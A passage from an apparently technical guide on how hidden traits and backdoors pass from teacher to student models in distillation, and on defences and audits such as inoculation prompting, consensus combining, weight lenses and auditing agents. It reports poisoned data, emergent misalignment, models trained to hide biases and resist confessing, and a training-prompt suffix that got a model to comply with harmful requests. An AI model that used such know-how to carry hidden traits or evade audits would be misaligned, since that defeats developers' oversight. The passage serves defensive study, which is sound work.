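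Their explanation is that the task and the prompt always appear together in the bad examples, so with those examples alone, either could be the cause of the cheating. Training tends to link it to the task. The clean examples contain the same kind of task without cheating, which leaves the prompt as the cause, so the prompt becomes a trigger. The experiments used small models and constructed data. The effect also requires a feature that is present in the bad examples and missing from the clean ones. In a pipeline that combines sources with different system prompts, the prompt can be that feature. A developer who trains a trial student on each source separately could find nothing wrong with any of them and still create a backdoor by combining them.

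## Changing the teacher or the training

A developer who has found or expects a trait can intervene at any point from choosing the teacher to deploying the student. An early change, such as replacing the teacher, removes the source of the trait but requires new data. Later changes can keep the data, but most work only if the developer already knows what the trait is.

### Repairing or replacing the teacher

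If the trait comes from an instruction in the teacher's system prompt, the developer can delete that instruction and regenerate the data. A trait in the teacher's weights is harder to remove. Blank and colleagues stopped nearly all transfer from a prompted teacher by subtracting the preference's steering vector from the teacher's activations. The same method may work on a fine-tuned teacher, where a single vector also causes most of the transfer. Calculating the vector requires a prompt that names the trait, so the developer must already know what the trait is. Number lists are also too simple a task to show whether the subtraction would make a teacher's ordinary answers worse.

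The developer could instead train the teacher until it no longer shows the trait. That repair is hard to verify, because in Tang and colleagues' experiments equally biased teachers passed on their preference to very different degrees. Auditing the data the repaired teacher generates would be safer than relying on questioning the teacher.

Replacing the teacher can work even if the developer doesn't know what the trait is, as long as the new teacher doesn't share it. Google DeepMind found with Gemini that replacing only some of the data can be enough, but to choose which answers to replace, the developer has to know the trait and guess its source. The new teacher may also be worse at the task, and it brings traits of its own.

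### A teacher with a different base

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, measured how much a different base model protects a student when the dataset is very large. A Qwen2.5-7B teacher prompted to love cats wrote one million number lists, and the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B students on them. The Qwen student named the cat in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named it in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. The researchers ran each setting only once, but repeated runs on 200,000 of the lists showed the same gap.

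So using different bases for the teacher and student prevents most of the hidden transfer even at this scale, but it does little against traits that can be visible in the teacher's answers. The developer needs to know the base of both models, and the provider of a closed teacher may not disclose the teacher's. The main drawback is that the developer can no longer use a fine-tuned copy of the student's own base to write the data, as the company in the customer-service example did for Part A.

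### Mixing data from several teachers

A developer who can't find one trustworthy teacher might combine several. With equal amounts of data from each, a student that fits the mixture learns the average of the teachers' probabilities. Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of 10%, and one of four teachers raises it to 30% while the others leave it alone. The average is 15%, so mixing cuts the increase to a quarter but does not remove it. The remaining increase may be too small to matter, since some traits pass only above a threshold. Making the mixture larger could undo the gain, because a student picks up more of a trait when it sees more different examples from the biased teacher.

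*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini et al., 2026) tested a mixture of six datasets, five containing harmful medical advice and one containing harmless advice. All six also taught the model to end its answers with a joke, which stood in for a useful skill. A student trained on the pooled data gave harmful advice in 8.8% of its medical answers, compared with 0.9% for the untrained model, and ended 87.5% of them with the joke. Averaging the LoRA weights of six students, each trained on one dataset, gave worse results on both measures (13.4% and 83.8%). The harmful advice was visible in the text, so these figures are only a rough guide to how mixing affects a hidden trait.

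Mixing data from different teachers requires no knowledge of the trait, but the teachers must not share it. Two teachers that learned from the same older model might share it. Mixing can also make a trait harder to find. When Clarke and colleagues added clean examples, the cheating became tied to one system prompt.

### Rewriting the text or masking part of it

A second model can rewrite the data, replacing the teacher's tokens while roughly keeping the meaning. This should weaken a signal that depends on the exact choice of tokens, much as rearranging the number lists did in the original study, but anything a reader could find in the meaning will survive. The rewriter also becomes a teacher. Blank and colleagues' biased models passed on their preferences by paraphrasing ordinary text, so a rewriter that shares the student's base model could remove one trait and add another. Rewriting can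 also introduce errors, particularly in code and mathematics, where small changes matter. Draganov and colleagues' poisoned data survived a range of data-level defences, so a developer should audit rewritten data as if it were new.

Masking leaves the text as it is but excludes chosen tokens from the training loss. Schrodi and colleagues stopped the transfer of animal preferences by masking the divergence tokens. But if the scores a developer uses to choose tokens have the wrong sign, masking will strengthen the trait. Long and Paulo showed this by leaving out the random numbers that most disfavoured elephants.

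*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* lists masking among the methods that require knowing the trait. A developer with access to the teacher could avoid this requirement by masking every token on which the teacher and the student make different predictions. But those are also the tokens from which the student would learn the task. Masking them does no harm when the data is random numbers, where there is nothing useful to learn, but it could seriously limit what the student learns from worked solutions.

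### Inoculation prompting

Another way to keep the teacher's text is to add an instruction that asks for the very trait the developer wants to avoid. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, call this inoculation. In one of their tests, the training data consisted of maths answers in Spanish and in capital letters, and the aim was to teach only the capitals:

1. They put the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example and left the answers unchanged.
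2. They fine-tuned the student as usual.
3. They removed the prompt and tested the student on other subjects.

The method works by reducing the training loss on the trait named in the system prompt. Suppose the base model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1% after an English question, but 99% with a system prompt to answer in Spanish. The gradient of the log loss with respect to that word's score is its probability minus 1, so the prompt shrinks the gradient from −0.99 to −0.01. Training then makes Spanish little more probable when the prompt is absent. Capital letters aren't mentioned in the prompt, so they still produce a large loss and the student learns to use them.

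Without inoculation, Qwen2.5-7B learned both habits. With it, the model answered in capitalised English 75% of the time under one test prompt and 35% under another, and it almost never answered in ordinary Spanish. The researchers also trained models on insecure code, which tends to make a model harmful on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" prevented nearly all of the wider harm, but the models still learned to write insecure code. Compared with models trained on the same code without the prompt, they did about as well on GPQA and MMLU, two standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and were slightly more willing to answer harmful requests, though this last difference was not statistically significant.

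Tan and colleagues found early evidence that inoculation also works on subliminal learning. They trained GPT-4.1 on about 30,000 number lists from an owl-loving copy of itself, which raised the share of answers naming the owl from about 10% to 25%. Adding a prompt such as "You really love owls" to the training examples prevented the rise, but a prompt about loving birds did not. Changing the system prompt between training and testing can weaken transfer by itself, but both prompts introduced such a change, so it alone does not explain the difference between them.

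The earlier mathematics suggests why this works for a prompted teacher. A student that trains with the teacher's own system prompt starts with the same probabilities as the teacher, so apart from the effect of filtering, the average gradient is zero and there is nothing to learn. But this can't be the full explanation, because a prompt about hating owls worked as well. Tan and colleagues suspect that the student learns to give the word "owl" more weight, not to like owls. This fits the fact that some students of cat-hating teachers named the cat as an animal they love.

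The prompt has to describe the trait, sometimes quite precisely. Prompts containing the word "malicious" worked almost completely against emergent misalignment, while "You are evil" was much less effective. A vaguer prompt, which mentioned "an unusual token" without naming it, was enough when the harmful behaviour appeared only after a secret trigger. But telling the model only that it was being trained to have an unusual behaviour did little. A developer who doesn't suspect a problem has no reason to write any of these prompts.

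A good lineage record partly solves this problem. If the company in the customer-service example has saved its teacher's system prompt, it can use that prompt for inoculation without working out which unwanted traits the prompt causes. But this also inoculates the student against the traits the company wanted, such as warm and brief answers. If the trait came from fine-tuning, no such prompt exists. The company could then try a prompt that SALVE recovers from the data, though it would have to test whether that prompt inoculates.

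Prompts can also bring out the trait after inoculation. The system prompt "You are evil" easily brought back the harmful behaviour in the models trained on insecure code, and even "You write secure code" brought back some of it. The experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning.

### Why regularization can make things worse

Feng and colleagues found that regularization, which is any constraint on how far or how freely training changes a model, increased side effects. A developer might expect it to reduce them, since a student that stays closer to its base has less room to acquire a trait.

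They varied three constraints: the LoRA rank, explicit penalties on the size of the weight change, and the number of different training examples, which limits how much a student can fit the data by memorising it. For each rank, and for full fine-tuning, they used the learning rate that produced the most transfer, excluding students that no longer wrote coherently. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat in 3% of its answers and a rank-1 student in 87%.

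The penalties test whether this effect is specific to LoRA. After each training step, an L2 penalty shrinks every number in the adapter by the same proportion, while an L1 penalty moves each one towards zero by a fixed amount. The table gives results from single runs on 10,000 lists. Its last column shows roughly how many directions the weight change is spread over.

| LoRA rank | Penalty | Answers naming a cat | Effective rank of the change |
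|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | 62% | 4.3 |
| 128 | None | 0% | 36.6 |
| 128 | L1 | 80% | 21.0 |
| 128 | L2 | 78% | 1.4 |
| 256 | L1 | 71% | 44.8 |
| 256 | L2 | 79% | 1.6 |

A rank-128 student that had not acquired the preference thus acquired it strongly when trained with a penalty. The pattern was similar for other kinds of data. When a teacher that favoured Catholicism answered ordinary instructions, the preference appeared in 53% of answers from a rank-2 student, 26% from a rank-256 student and 14% from a fully fine-tuned student. An L2 penalty raised the rank-256 figure to 52%. In DPO on selected preference pairs, a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model also increased transfer.

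Feng and colleagues propose that these preferences are simple changes to a model. Many weight changes can fit 10,000 number lists, including some that memorise individual lists. A constraint favours the simpler changes, and a general preference for cats is a simple change that makes all the lists a little more probable. In the rank-256 student with the L2 penalty, keeping only the strongest direction in each weight matrix preserved the whole preference, which agrees with Blank and colleagues' steering-vector account.

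If the explanation is right, a more complicated trait should need a higher rank. The habit of answering in French when a prompt contains a female name transferred best at ranks 3 to 8, while letter counting transferred about equally at every rank from 1 to 128. These results support the explanation only weakly, because each test used one teacher. Transfer also does not require a low-rank weight change. A fully fine-tuned student trained on a million lists named the owl in 86% of its answers, although its weight change was spread over more than 1,900 directions.

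The finding also explains the conflicting LoRA results. With the learning rate tuned at each rank, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256, whereas Nief and colleagues had reported that it rose at first. Preferences for frogs and rabbits, which had not passed to students in Blank and colleagues' experiments, passed strongly at rank 1. With 10,000 examples, transfer at high ranks remained weak even when the lists were freshly generated, so the earlier dataset alone does not explain why high ranks need more data.

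These results do not mean that developers should train without constraints. The researchers chose learning rates to maximise transfer, so their figures are closer to a worst case than to what a typical developer would see. When they chose the rate that gave the best predictions on unseen lists, as a developer might, preferences for cats and dolphins still passed at low ranks, but those for owls and dogs passed only weakly at any rank. Full fine-tuning takes more memory than LoRA and is not a dependable defence even on a small dataset, because it failed to stop transfer with only 10,000 lists when the teacher had a steering vector instead of a prompt. It is safer to conclude that a low rank or a penalty provides no protection, and that an audit should use the settings planned for the real run.

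### Combining models by consensus

Averaging several teachers leaves part of a trait in place, but a developer can combine them more strictly. In Narang and colleagues' method, the developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each dataset. For each token of a response, all the copies receive the same prompt and text so far, and a rule combines their probabilities for the next token. The minimum rule gives each token the lowest probability that any copy gives it. The base-relative rule starts from the base model's probability and applies the smallest change that any copy made, but only if all the copies changed it in the same direction. Both rules then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

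Suppose the base model gives the word "panda" a probability of 5%, one copy gives it 60% and another still gives it 5%. Before rescaling, both rules return 5%. If both copies have raised the probability of a joke's first word from 1% to at least 90%, both rules return at least 90%. However, Narang and colleagues prove that a penalty that keeps one student close to every copy, taken alone, favours an average of the copies, so part of the increase for "panda" can remain.

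The developer can run all the copies whenever someone uses the system, which multiplies the computation for every token. Alternatively, the developer can have the copies write new answers to all the training prompts and train a fresh student on those. The table shows the results of both options on the six medical datasets.

| Method | Harmful medical answers | Answers ending with the joke |
|---|---|---|
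| Untrained model | 0.9% | 0% |
| One student, pooled data | 8.8% | 87.5% |
| Copies combined by the minimum rule | 6.9% | 80.3% |
| Copies combined by the base-relative rule | 1.6% | 78.4% |
| Student trained on the base-relative answers | 3.8% | 63.4% |

The base-relative rule removed most of the harm with a modest downside, but the student trained with it lost more of the useful habit. Part of that loss may come from differences in how the researchers ran the two tests. In a test on classifying users' requests, all four sources taught the task, and up to three also taught harmful medical advice. The students kept their skill, with 86.4–87.5% accuracy compared with 65.8% for the untrained model, and gave harmful advice in 2.5–5.0% of their medical answers.

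To test the method on subliminal learning, the researchers used two datasets that both taught the joke. One also contained number lists from a panda-loving model, and the other contained lists from an eagle-loving model. The final student ended 86.17% of its answers with the joke, and its preferences for the two animals exceeded the base model's by a combined 0.55 percentage points. If both sets of lists had come from a panda-loving model, the two copies would have agreed on pandas and the method would have kept the preference.

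Either rule can block a trait even when most of the datasets teach it, because one copy without the trait can be enough. The same strictness can remove a useful skill. When only three of four datasets taught the joke, it never appeared under the minimum rule, but it appeared in 81% of answers under a rule that required any three copies to agree. In the medical tests, however, harmful answers under this looser rule rose from 1 in 80 to 36 in 80 as the number of harmful copies grew from one to three. Any such rule works only if more datasets teach the skill than teach any single unwanted trait.

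The developer needs to know which examples came from which source, but doesn't need to know what the trait is. The developer also needs to know whether the sources are really different, since four vendors that used the same teacher model could all supply the same trait. The customer-service dataset would also be a poor candidate as it stands, because its three parts teach different tasks and requiring agreement among them would tend to discard skills that only one part teaches. The company would need to have several unrelated teachers answer the same questions.

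### Choosing among the options

When the trait is unknown and the developer has to keep the teacher, there may be no second source to compare it with. If that teacher can generate several varied datasets, STIFLE can estimate the trait's direction in the weights and subtract it after training. However, subtracting between about one and five times the student's component along that direction brought an animal preference back and sharply reduced performance. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* therefore recommends identifying the trait first, building a test for it, and subtracting the smallest amount that lets the student pass.

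In the table below, a teacher counts as irreplaceable if no other model can do the task, or if the developer has a finished dataset and cannot generate another.

| | Teacher replaceable | Teacher not replaceable |
|---|---|---|
| **Trait known** | Delete the instruction that causes the trait, or switch to a teacher that lacks it, preferably with a different base. Replace at least the answers most closely related to the trait, then audit the new data. | Inoculate with a prompt that names the trait, and test the student under several system prompts. If the teacher's weights are available and new data is possible, subtract the trait's steering vector while it writes. |
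| **Trait unknown** | Switch to a teacher with a different base that did not learn from the old one. If no single teacher is trustworthy, have several unrelated ones answer the same prompts and combine them by consensus. | With several varied datasets from the teacher, use STIFLE. With one dataset, search for the trait with SALVE and, if it turns up, treat it as known. If it doesn't, train a student with a different base, or use full fine-tuning on a small dataset as a weaker precaution. |

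## Testing the trained student

Audits and repairs can miss a trait, so a developer still has to test the finished student. The basic test compares the student's answers with a matched control's. A developer who has the weights can also compare the student's internals with its base model's, which may reveal a trait that nobody thought to ask about.

### Training a matched control

The student and the control should differ only in their teacher. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) uses equally strict matching for a different problem. It compares models trained on the same prompts and harmless examples, in the same order and with the same random seed and settings. The models differed only in whether their training responses complied with harmful requests or refused them.

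To test for trait transfer, the developer can compare the student with a control model. The developer has the untouched base model answer the prompts in the student's dataset, filters those answers in the same way, and trains the control on them. If the filter rejects some of the new answers, the developer should generate replacements so that both datasets cover the same prompts. Both models then receive any signal that comes from which prompts survived filtering, so the comparison measures only the effect of the answers.

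As in the owl experiment, the untouched base model is not an adequate control by itself. For the same reason, *SilentCall* (2026), which looks for backdoors by measuring how far a model's weights have moved, compared each poisoned model with one trained the same way on only the clean half of the data. It also compared the two after equal numbers of training steps, to check that the poisoned model's weights had not moved farther just because it was trained for longer.

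In the customer-service example, the company can build a control for Part A by replacing support-2's answers with the base model's and leaving Parts B and C unchanged. If it also replaced the rewritten replies in Part B, it could not tell which part had caused a difference between the students. Both students would train on the transcripts in Part C, which have no matched control, so a trait from Part C could appear equally in both and the comparison would not reveal it.

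### How many answers the test needs

Suppose the control shows a trait in 12% of its answers, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 20%. The usual approximation for the number of answers needed from each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it would detect a real rise of this size four times in five. With these rates,

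n = 7.84 × (0.1056 + 0.16) / 0.0064 ≈ 325

A slightly more exact formula gives 329, so the developer should plan for about 330 answers from each model.

Rare behaviours take many more answers to detect. If a student does something once in 1,000 answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n answers is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 3,000 answers. The control model might do it equally often, so seeing it once does not show that the training data caused it. If the control never does it, the student has to do it at least six times in an equal number of answers for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, an 80% chance of seeing it at least six times requires about 8,000 answers from each model.

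These figures assume that the answers are independent, which they are not if the developer asks a few questions many times. One question may draw out the trait and another may not, whatever the number of repeats. With m answers to each question, n answers are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. If ρ is 0.1, asking 10 questions 33 times each gives 330 answers that are worth about 79. Even unlimited repeats of those 10 questions would never be worth more than 100. It is better to ask 330 different questions once each. Both models should get the same questions, and the developer should compare them question by question, so that differences in how strongly each question draws out the trait mostly cancel.

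Results also vary between training runs. Amjith and colleagues trained three students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats, then asked each student which animal it hated. One student named a cat in 60% of its answers, and the other two in 0% and 0.4%. If a trait appears in one training run out of three, a developer who trains a single student has a 67% chance of missing it. Three runs reduce that chance to 30%, and eight to 4%.

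The number of training runs worth doing depends on what the developer is deciding. Releasing a single model requires thorough tests of that model, while approving a dataset for reuse requires testing several students trained on it. Several controls are useful in either case, because they show how much two models can differ by chance.

### Which prompts and traits to test

The developer should ask the questions under the exact system prompt used in training, the deployment prompt if it differs, an empty prompt, and a few prompts that customers might write. The training prompt is essential because preferences learned from number lists can be strong under that prompt and nearly disappear under another. The developer should also keep the results for each prompt separate, because if a trait rises by 40 points under one prompt and not at all under three others, the average rise is only 10 points.

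The test should also cover related traits, which students often acquire too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* measured this with sets of 30 colours, animals or cities. For a teacher that favours z, the researchers calculated the student's gain for every possible answer z′:

SL(z, z′) = average over questions of log [p_student(z′) / p_base(z′)]

The tests used ten questions, such as "What's your favorite color?", and covered several models and kinds of training data, including number lists, mathematics solutions and code. In 678 of 900 cases, at least one other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. In 508 of those cases, the answers that gained more included one from the same group as the favourite, such as another shade of red.

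Of the 30 possible answers, the teacher's favourite gained the most in 222 of the 900 cases, compared with about 30 expected if gains were random. It is therefore the best single trait to test, but a test limited to it would often miss the largest change, because another answer gained the most in the other 678 cases.

In one case, the teacher loved vermilion. Its student's average log-probability was higher than a control student's by 10.89 for red, 6.21 for scarlet and only 0.16 for vermilion. This made red about 54,000 times as likely as in the control, and vermilion about 1.2 times as likely. The factor for red is so large only because the control gave red a tiny probability, so a developer should also check how often the student gives an answer. The paper found the same general pattern with final probabilities, although the order of the competing traits sometimes changed.

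Training can also weaken a trait in the student. When the researchers told a teacher to love two colours that pull the model's activations in opposing directions, the student's preference for one colour rose above the control and its preference for the other fell below it in 58% of pairs. This happened in only 22% of pairs that pull in similar directions. Tests should therefore measure decreases in a trait as well as increases.

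A developer who has the teacher's system prompt can choose related traits to test by calculating the prompt's steering vector, adding it to the base model and seeing which answers become more probable. Across twelve experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, correlations between the effects of steering and the student's gains ranged from 0.35 to 0.81. All the students in the paper shared a base model with their teacher and used rank-8 LoRA, so these patterns may not hold for other students. For a trait such as flattery, the developer also has to rely on judgement, and could sensibly add tests for praising poor work, agreeing with false claims and giving way when a user objects.

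Testing many traits produces false alarms, as in a likelihood audit. With 20 traits and four prompts, about four of the 80 comparisons would cross the 5% threshold by chance. The developer can use these comparisons to choose candidate traits, then retest each one with new questions.

### Auditing agents

A language model can do some of this investigation. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether a customer of a fine-tuning service had made a model harmful. The agent could read the training data and question both the original and the fine-tuned model. In some versions of the test, it could also get a summary of the whole dataset, execute code, and run a set of 330 harmful requests, which it could adapt to the suspected attack. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

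The researchers tested the agent on eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuning jobs, with 20 separate audits of each. They counted a score above a threshold as a detection and set the threshold based on how many false alarms they would accept.

| What the agent could use | Detected with no false alarms | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
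| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data and questions, ten audits combined | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Data, summary, questions, adapted requests and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Another agent combined audits by reading ten finished reports, investigating further and giving its own score. This raised detection from 5.6% to 49.4% with no false alarms allowed. A single audit cost about $1, so the combined version would cost a little over $10, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning.

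The columns for 0% and 1% false alarms are less precise than they look, because they depend on 100 audits of only five harmless models. One unusually high score for a harmless model can change the threshold for every attack. For example, adding the dataset summary to an agent that already had the data, the questions and the adapted requests reduced the detection rate at 0% false alarms from 45.3% to 0%.

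Even if the results are taken at face value, a clean audit is weak evidence that a job is harmless. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best agent passed 43.8% of attacks and 99% of harmless jobs, so by Bayes' rule a pass multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.438 / 0.99, or about 0.44. An alarm is much stronger evidence of an attack, but if only one job in 100 is an attack, about 64% of alarms will still be false.

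Subliminal learning was the hardest attack to detect. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on number lists from a misaligned teacher, and the lists gave the agent no clue it could use to question the model. With most other attacks, the agent could find such a clue in the data. For instance, it could learn a cipher from a few examples and then write a harmful request in that cipher.

When the agent did detect this attack, its reasoning was often partly mistaken. It suspected that instructions in the data such as "just the numbers" were a way to bypass the model's safeguards, so it added them to harmful requests, and the model complied. Egler and colleagues note that the original subliminal-learning study used a similar suffix to bring out misalignment. The detections therefore support testing a student with wording from its training prompts, but do not show that the agent could recognise a hidden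 trait.

*AuditBench* (2026) later tested an investigator agent on 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours. Some tools that worked well alone did not help the agent. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model under test. Behaviours learned from synthetic documents were easier to find than those learned from demonstrations, and models trained more effectively not to confess were harder to audit. These results support testing with many different prompts, but they do not give a detection rate for subliminal learning.

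### Comparing the student with its base model

Testing a model with questions reveals a behaviour only if one of the questions prompts it. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares the answers and next-token probabilities of a fine-tuned model and its base on a fixed list of tasks. With the poisoned task removed from the list, the method failed to identify most of the poisoned models. Comparing the models on unrelated text, or comparing their weights, can reduce the need to guess which task was poisoned.

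Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. At each of the first five token positions, they calculated

δ = average of (h_student − h_base)

where h is the residual stream at a middle layer. They translated δ into the words it promotes, and also added it to the student's activations to exaggerate whatever the student had learned. An agent based on GPT-5 received the results and tried to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning.

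With the activation results and five prompts to both models, the agent identified the broad purpose for 91% of the 33 models. Without the activation results, the best agent identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Only one of the 33 models came from subliminal learning, a Qwen2.5-7B student that had learned a preference for cats from number lists. The agent identified this preference without prompting the student, because δ promoted words including "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

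That result is encouraging, but the fine-tuning data in these experiments was unusually uniform. When Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the training data for models taught false facts, even one part in ten often weakened the signal considerably. When the two kinds of text were mixed equally, the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. A customer-service dataset drawn from several sources may leave a similarly faint signal.

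In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) instead compared the two models' scores for possible next tokens. At each position in the sample text, they listed the 100 tokens whose scores had risen most, then counted how often each token appeared on these lists. With 1,000 text samples and 30 positions in each, a token can appear up to 30,000 times, so a small but consistent increase stands out. The method found more relevant tokens than activation differences did, including when there was twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data. It needs no activations, but both models must use the same tokenizer, the rule for splitting text into tokens.

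In a harder test, Kocher and colleagues examined a Llama model with 52 implanted biases that further training had taught it to hide. The top tokens matched at least a third of the biases. For example, "chocolate" matched a bias about adding chocolate to recipes. But the researchers had the list of biases when they looked for matches, and an auditor who saw only "chocolate" would still have to work out the bias. The choice of sample text also matters, since a bias about colour words in Spanish appeared only when the text included other languages.

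The weights themselves can also reveal a trait. Amjith and colleagues developed a weight lens that compares a LoRA update with the base model's representation of each word. For a word w, the score is

s(w) = Σₘ ‖τ′ₘ ΔWₘ‖²

where ΔWₘ is the update to one weight matrix, τₘ is the direction that represents w at that matrix's layer, and τ′ₘ is its transpose. A high score means that a large part of what the update adds to the residual stream points towards w. The auditor doesn't need the training data and doesn't have to run the student.

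The researchers applied the lens to 30 students, each trained on 100,000 number lists. The lens ranked the teacher's trait first among 12,688 English words for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. For students of a cat-loving teacher, "kitten" came first. When the researchers instead ranked just 30 possible answers by how much training had raised their probability, the right answer came first for only 5 students. Related answers had often gained more, such as "hawk" for students of an eagle-loving teacher.

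When words are ranked by score, one always comes first, even for a student without a trait. The researchers therefore trained ten neutral students and measured how far each word's score lay outside the neutral range. If one student with a trait and one neutral student are picked at random, the student with the trait has the larger maximum deviation at least 99.8% of the time.

The lens worked less well when the teacher hated something. For the 19 students of such teachers, the lens's top ten words never included the hated thing and were negative words such as "coward". When the researchers added phrases such as "hate owl" as candidates, the correct phrase came first for 11 of the 19. An auditor may therefore learn that the teacher hated something without learning what it was. All the teachers were prompted to have a simple preference, and nobody has shown that the lens can identify a habit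 such as deleting files too readily.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) extends the search of weight changes to backdoors, using models trained with LoRA and by full fine-tuning. It notes that some earlier measures need a target word, which a real auditor does not have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) instead trains the suspect model a little further on a behaviour. Unusually fast learning suggests that the behaviour was already there, but the auditor still has to choose which behaviour to train.

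| Method | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a matched control | Answers from both students | Covers only the chosen traits and prompts |
| Auditing agent | Training data, and answers from the student and its base | Often misses subliminal learning |
| *Diff Mining* | Next-token scores from the student and its base | Returns words that need interpretation |
| Activation differences | Activations of the student and its base | Fades when the training data is mixed |
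| Weight lens | Weights of the student and its base, plus neutral students | Tested on LoRA updates and simple preferences |

A customer of a commercial fine-tuning service can usually see only the model's answers, so it can test the model only with questions or an agent. The company in the customer-service example has the model's weights and can use every method in the table.

### Deciding whether to release

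The developer should decide before testing how large a rise in the trait would matter. Suppose the developer will not accept a rise in flattery of 3 percentage points or more. It asks each model 330 questions and finds flattery in 41 answers from the student and 40 from the control. The difference is 0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7 to 5.3. The result is not statistically significant, but the test is inconclusive because a rise of 3 points is still possible. With 2,000 questions and almost the same rates, the interval would run from −1.7 to 2.3, which would exclude a rise of 3 points or more.

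A positive result is a rise in the trait that the developer has confirmed with new questions. It justifies holding the release if the rise is large enough to matter, but it does not show how the trait passed to the student. To find out, the developer can train a student with a different base model on the same data. If the trait appears there too, it is probably visible in the text, at least faintly, and replacing the relevant answers may help. If it does not, a hidden signal becomes more likely. After any repair, the developer needs to test the new student with different questions, because adjusting a model until it passes the same test may fix only its answers to those questions.

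A result is **negative** if its interval excludes an increase in the trait large enough to matter. A negative result justifies releasing the model with respect to that trait, under the prompts tested. The developer should repeat the test after further training or a change of system prompt.

An **inconclusive** result does not count as a pass, and the best response is to ask the student more questions, or to train more students if the runs disagree. If that is impractical, the decision depends on the possible harm. A company might release a chatbot that could be slightly too flattering and monitor its answers, but it should not give an agent permission to delete customer records while a test for destructive actions is inconclusive. A suspicious word from the weight lens or *Diff Mining* is also inconclusive until the developer finds a matching change in behaviour.

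The lineage record should include the test even when the model fails. For the larger flattery test, the company might add this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Student | Exact checkpoint, base model, training settings and random seed |
| Control | Same training, with Part A answered by the untouched base model |
| Limit set before the test | A rise of 3 points in flattery |
| Questions | 2,000 different questions, each asked once; questions and answers saved |
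| Result with the training prompt | Student 12.3%, control 12.0%; interval −1.7 to 2.3 points |
| Result with an empty prompt | Student 11.0%, control 11.2%; interval −2.1 to 1.7 points |
| Related traits | Praise for poor work, agreement with false claims; results saved |
| Internal comparison | *Diff Mining* on general web text; top 100 tokens saved |
| Not tested | Traits from Part C; variation between training runs |
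| Decision | Released for customer service; test again if the system prompt changes |

The company should also keep the control and the base model's weights, since *Localize-and-Detect* and the other comparisons are impossible without the base. If the student later writes training data, as support-2 did, the record for that dataset should link to this one, so that the next developer can see which of the student's traits the company tested.
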